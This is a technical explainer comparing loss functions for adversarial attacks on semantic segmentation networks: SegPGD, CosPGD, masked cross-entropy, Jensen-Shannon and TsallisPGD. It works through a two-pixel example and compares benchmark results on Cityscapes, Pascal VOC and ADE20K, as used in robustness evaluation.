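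Suppose a network labels each pixel as road or pavement, and two pixels both show road. The network already labels the first as pavement, but labels the second as road with high confidence. The attacker can change the input by a single number $\delta$ between −1 and 1.

| | Already wrong | Still confident |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for road and pavement | 0 and 3 | 3 and 0 |
| Probability of road | 4.7% | 95.3% |
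| Cross-entropy weight on road | −0.953 | −0.047 |
| Cross-entropy weight on pavement | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Change in pavement's margin per unit of $\delta$ | +1 | −4 |

Moving left to $\delta = -1$ would leave both pixels wrong, with pavement's margin dropping from 3 to 2 on the first pixel and rising from −3 to 1 on the second. But the first pixel's push is 20 times as large, which outweighs the second pixel being four times as sensitive to $\delta$, so gradient steps on the summed loss move right. At $\delta = 1$, the first pixel is more wrong and the second is more firmly correct.

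A better optimiser wouldn't help, because the summed cross-entropy is higher at $\delta = 1$, where one pixel is wrong (4.02), than at $\delta = -1$, where both are (3.44). Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that in real networks, too, a larger loss need not mean more misclassified pixels. When they attacked an adversarially trained network with ordinary PGD, the pixels that were already wrong accounted for most of the loss.

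### Masks and weights

The earliest remedy was to ignore pixels that the attack had already fooled. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) choose a wrong label for each pixel and raise its logit relative to the true class's. At each step they sum the gradients of only the pixels that are still classified correctly. On one network this cut mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1%, while the same perturbations with their values shuffled left it at 65.5%. Metzen and colleagues, whose attacks aim for a chosen labelling, drop a pixel from the loss once the network predicts its target label with probability above 0.75.

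A mask has a cost. In the two-pixel example, moving left weakens the attack on the first pixel, and a masked loss takes no account of this until that pixel is correct again. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring fooled pixels throughout an attack let some of them revert after a few iterations. Their attack, SegPGD, weights the two groups instead:

$$L = (1-\lambda) \sum_{\text{correct}} L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{\text{wrong}} L_{CE}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

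$\lambda$ is zero at the first of $T$ steps, so only the correctly classified pixels count. It rises to almost one half by the last step, when the attack weights correctly and incorrectly classified pixels nearly equally.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) object in *CosPGD* that this sharp division ignores the network's confidence and makes the gradient's direction fluctuate. They instead multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector of its true class. This weight falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the true class loses probability. On DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, 100 iterations cut mIoU to 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD.

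Croce and colleagues tried both approaches. Their masked cross-entropy counts only correctly classified pixels. Their other loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label vector, is bounded, and its gradient vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero. They note that a vanishing gradient would be undesirable in an attack on a single label, because it would make a confident wrong prediction very hard to change. In segmentation, it lets the attack work on other pixels.

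The more effective loss depended on the budget. On one robust network, with a budget of 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon loss left accuracy at 88.7% and masked cross-entropy left it at 89.2%. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy was the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 31.5% compared with 38.6% for Jensen-Shannon. Croce and colleagues suggest that fooled pixels can easily revert when the budget is small, but lie far from the decision boundary when it is large, so the attack can safely ignore them.

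Minimum-norm attacks need a different mask. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) look for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify at least 99% of the pixels, with a separate condition for each pixel. As the attack proceeds, they gradually mask out up to 1% of the pixels, the hardest to misclassify, because a few of these could force a larger change to the whole image. Their attack needed an average change below 1/255 on every Cityscapes network they tested.

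### Tsallis cross-entropy

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace these separate weighting rules with a single adjustable loss, the Tsallis cross-entropy:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

The parameter $q$ is unrelated to the shares $q_k$ in the section on cross-entropy. As $q$ approaches 1, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ it is simply $1 - p_y$. For any $q$ below 1 it can't exceed $1/(1-q)$, so no pixel can raise the total without limit. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times a weight:

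$$\nabla_z L_q = p_y^{\,1-q} \, \nabla_z L_{CE}$$

For $q$ below 1 the weight is close to zero on pixels that are confidently wrong and close to 1 on pixels that are confidently correct. The cross-entropy gradient does the reverse, so their product peaks somewhere in between. The total push on a pixel is $p_y^{\,1-q}(1-p_y)$, which is largest at

$$p_y^* = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

Lowering $q$ moves this peak towards confident pixels, from 0.5 at $q = 0$ to 0.75 at $q = -2$. Because the weight never exceeds 1, the loss emphasises pixels near the peak by weakening the gradients of the others. For sign-based steps, this has the same effect as strengthening the gradients near the peak. A pixel whose true class has a probability of 99.99% still gets very little push.

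Tsallis cross-entropy changes how the attack divides its effort among pixels, but not how it divides effort among the rival classes within a pixel. It multiplies all of a pixel's logit weights by the same factor, $p_y^{\,1-q}$, so each rival class keeps the share it has under cross-entropy. Pixel accuracy and mIoU, like robust accuracy, do not depend on how far a pixel's true class falls once a rival leads.

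The next table compares several losses on the two-pixel example, with the CosPGD weight held fixed while the gradient is computed. The attack moves left and fools both pixels only if the ratio in the second column is below 4.

| | True-class probability with the strongest push | Push on the wrong pixel, relative to the confident one | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ($q = 1$) | 0 | 20 | Right |
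| Tsallis, $q = 0.5$ | 0.33 | 4.5 | Right |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.32 | 4.3 | Right |
| CosPGD | 0.5 | 1 | Left |
| Tsallis, $q = 0$ | 0.5 | 1 | Left |
| Tsallis, $q = -2$ | 0.75 | 0.002 | Left |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0 | Left |

The Jensen-Shannon loss behaves almost like Tsallis cross-entropy with $q = 0.5$. In published results on a robust UPerNet, a segmentation network trained on the Pascal VOC photographs, attacks using the two losses left accuracies within 0.1 points of each other at all three budgets. On a Cityscapes network, however, the accuracies differed by as much as two points.

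### Sweeping the parameter

Matyasko and colleagues first ran attacks with $q$ fixed at −3, −2, −1, 0, 0.5 or 1, and no value was best everywhere. On the UPerNet, $q = 0.5$ gave the lowest accuracy at a budget of 4/255, $q = 0$ at 8/255 and $q = -1$ at 12/255. At the largest budget, ordinary cross-entropy left accuracy at 52.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best fixed value.

Their full attack, TsallisPGD, therefore raises $q$ steadily during the run. They compared six schedules on held-out images and chose the one that goes from −2 to 1. The attack at first pushes hardest on pixels whose true-class probability is 0.75, and this peak moves down to zero as the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

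The two-pixel example shows why ending with cross-entropy need not undo the progress made by earlier steps. With $q = -2$, the attack moves left and fools the confident pixel. At $\delta = -1$ both pixels are wrong, and cross-entropy also pushes left because the newly fooled pixel now has a large weight. Cross-entropy therefore keeps both pixels wrong from this point, even though it fails when started from the clean image.

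*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sweeps in the opposite order, so it isn't clear which order is better. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with correctly classified pixels whose top probability is below 0.8, then raises this threshold to include more confident ones. The idea is that a network uses neighbouring pixels to correct its predictions, so errors at uncertain pixels should spread. Song, Zhou and colleagues also found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect. Rounding could explain this, since cross-entropy has no gradient when the confidence rounds to exactly 1.

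On Pascal VOC, EroSeg cut mIoU below 3% within ten iterations and beat PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. But its threshold passes 0.98 by the third step, so the ordering lasts only briefly. The loss also gives object pixels more than twice the weight of background pixels, and the gain may come as much from that weighting as from the ordering. Song and colleagues did not compare EroSeg with TsallisPGD.

### TsallisPGD against the other losses

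Matyasko and colleagues tested TsallisPGD on Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with about 150 classes. They attacked seven networks, two trained on clean images and five trained to resist attacks, at three budgets each. The budgets ranged from 0.25/255 to 1/255 on the weaker networks and from 4/255 to 12/255 on the three strongest. Every attack ran for 300 iterations with the same optimiser. The table gives pixel accuracy for six of the 21 settings, all on networks trained to resist attacks.

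| | Cross-entropy | SegPGD | CosPGD | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 0.5/255 | 42.2% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 26.2% | 27.3% |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, 1/255 | 16.2% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 8/255 | 77.2% | 73.0% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet, 12/255 | 53.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
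| ADE20K, Segmenter, 8/255 | 39.8% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 34.4% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, 12/255 | 19.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 9.1% |

TsallisPGD produced the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of the 21 settings, and the lowest mIoU in 13. Its average rank among the six attacks was 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. Masked cross-entropy was next best for accuracy (2.43), and CosPGD was next best for mIoU (2.57). Plain cross-entropy ranked last in almost every setting.

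These ranks overstate TsallisPGD's lead. It never beat the best of the other five by more than 0.8 points of accuracy, and on Cityscapes it trailed by up to 1.4 points. Most of the improvement comes from replacing plain cross-entropy, and any of the other losses provides much of it.

The evidence for sweeping $q$ is weaker still. On the three networks where Matyasko and colleagues tried both, TsallisPGD matched the best fixed value or beat it by at most 0.8 points. But their two sets of results differ in accuracy by up to 1.6 points even for plain cross-entropy, so a lead this small could be noise. The sweep's practical advantage is that an evaluator doesn't have to search for the right $q$ on each network. Keeping the best result from several fixed values is stronger, at 27.2% on the UPerNet at 12/255 compared with 30.7% for the sweep, but it takes several times as much computation.

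Using one optimiser for every loss also corrects an earlier comparison. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD, but ran their own losses with APGD, which adjusts its step size, and a budget that starts at twice the limit and shrinks to it. On the UPerNet at 12/255, CosPGD left accuracy at 56.6% in their tests and 34.6% in the newer tests. Masked cross-entropy left it at 31.5% in both, so most of the apparent 25-point gap between the two losses came from the optimiser.

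### Small objects

Pixel accuracy counts every pixel equally, so large areas dominate it. An attack that aims to lower mIoU should weight pixels differently. Croce and colleagues show that mIoU can't exceed the average accuracy over classes, and they weight each pixel by one over the number of pixels in its class. On the UPerNet at 12/255, this weighting cut mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for ordinary masked cross-entropy, but left pixel accuracy more than five points higher.

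In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked 22 defended networks with ten attacks each and kept the most damaging result for each image. No single attack was best on all the networks. On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images fell from 91.2% accuracy to 0.5% under attack. The same network trained only on attacked images kept 39.3%, but this figure overstates its robustness. Excluding background pixels, its accuracy was 8.2% under attack and only 40.6% on clean images.
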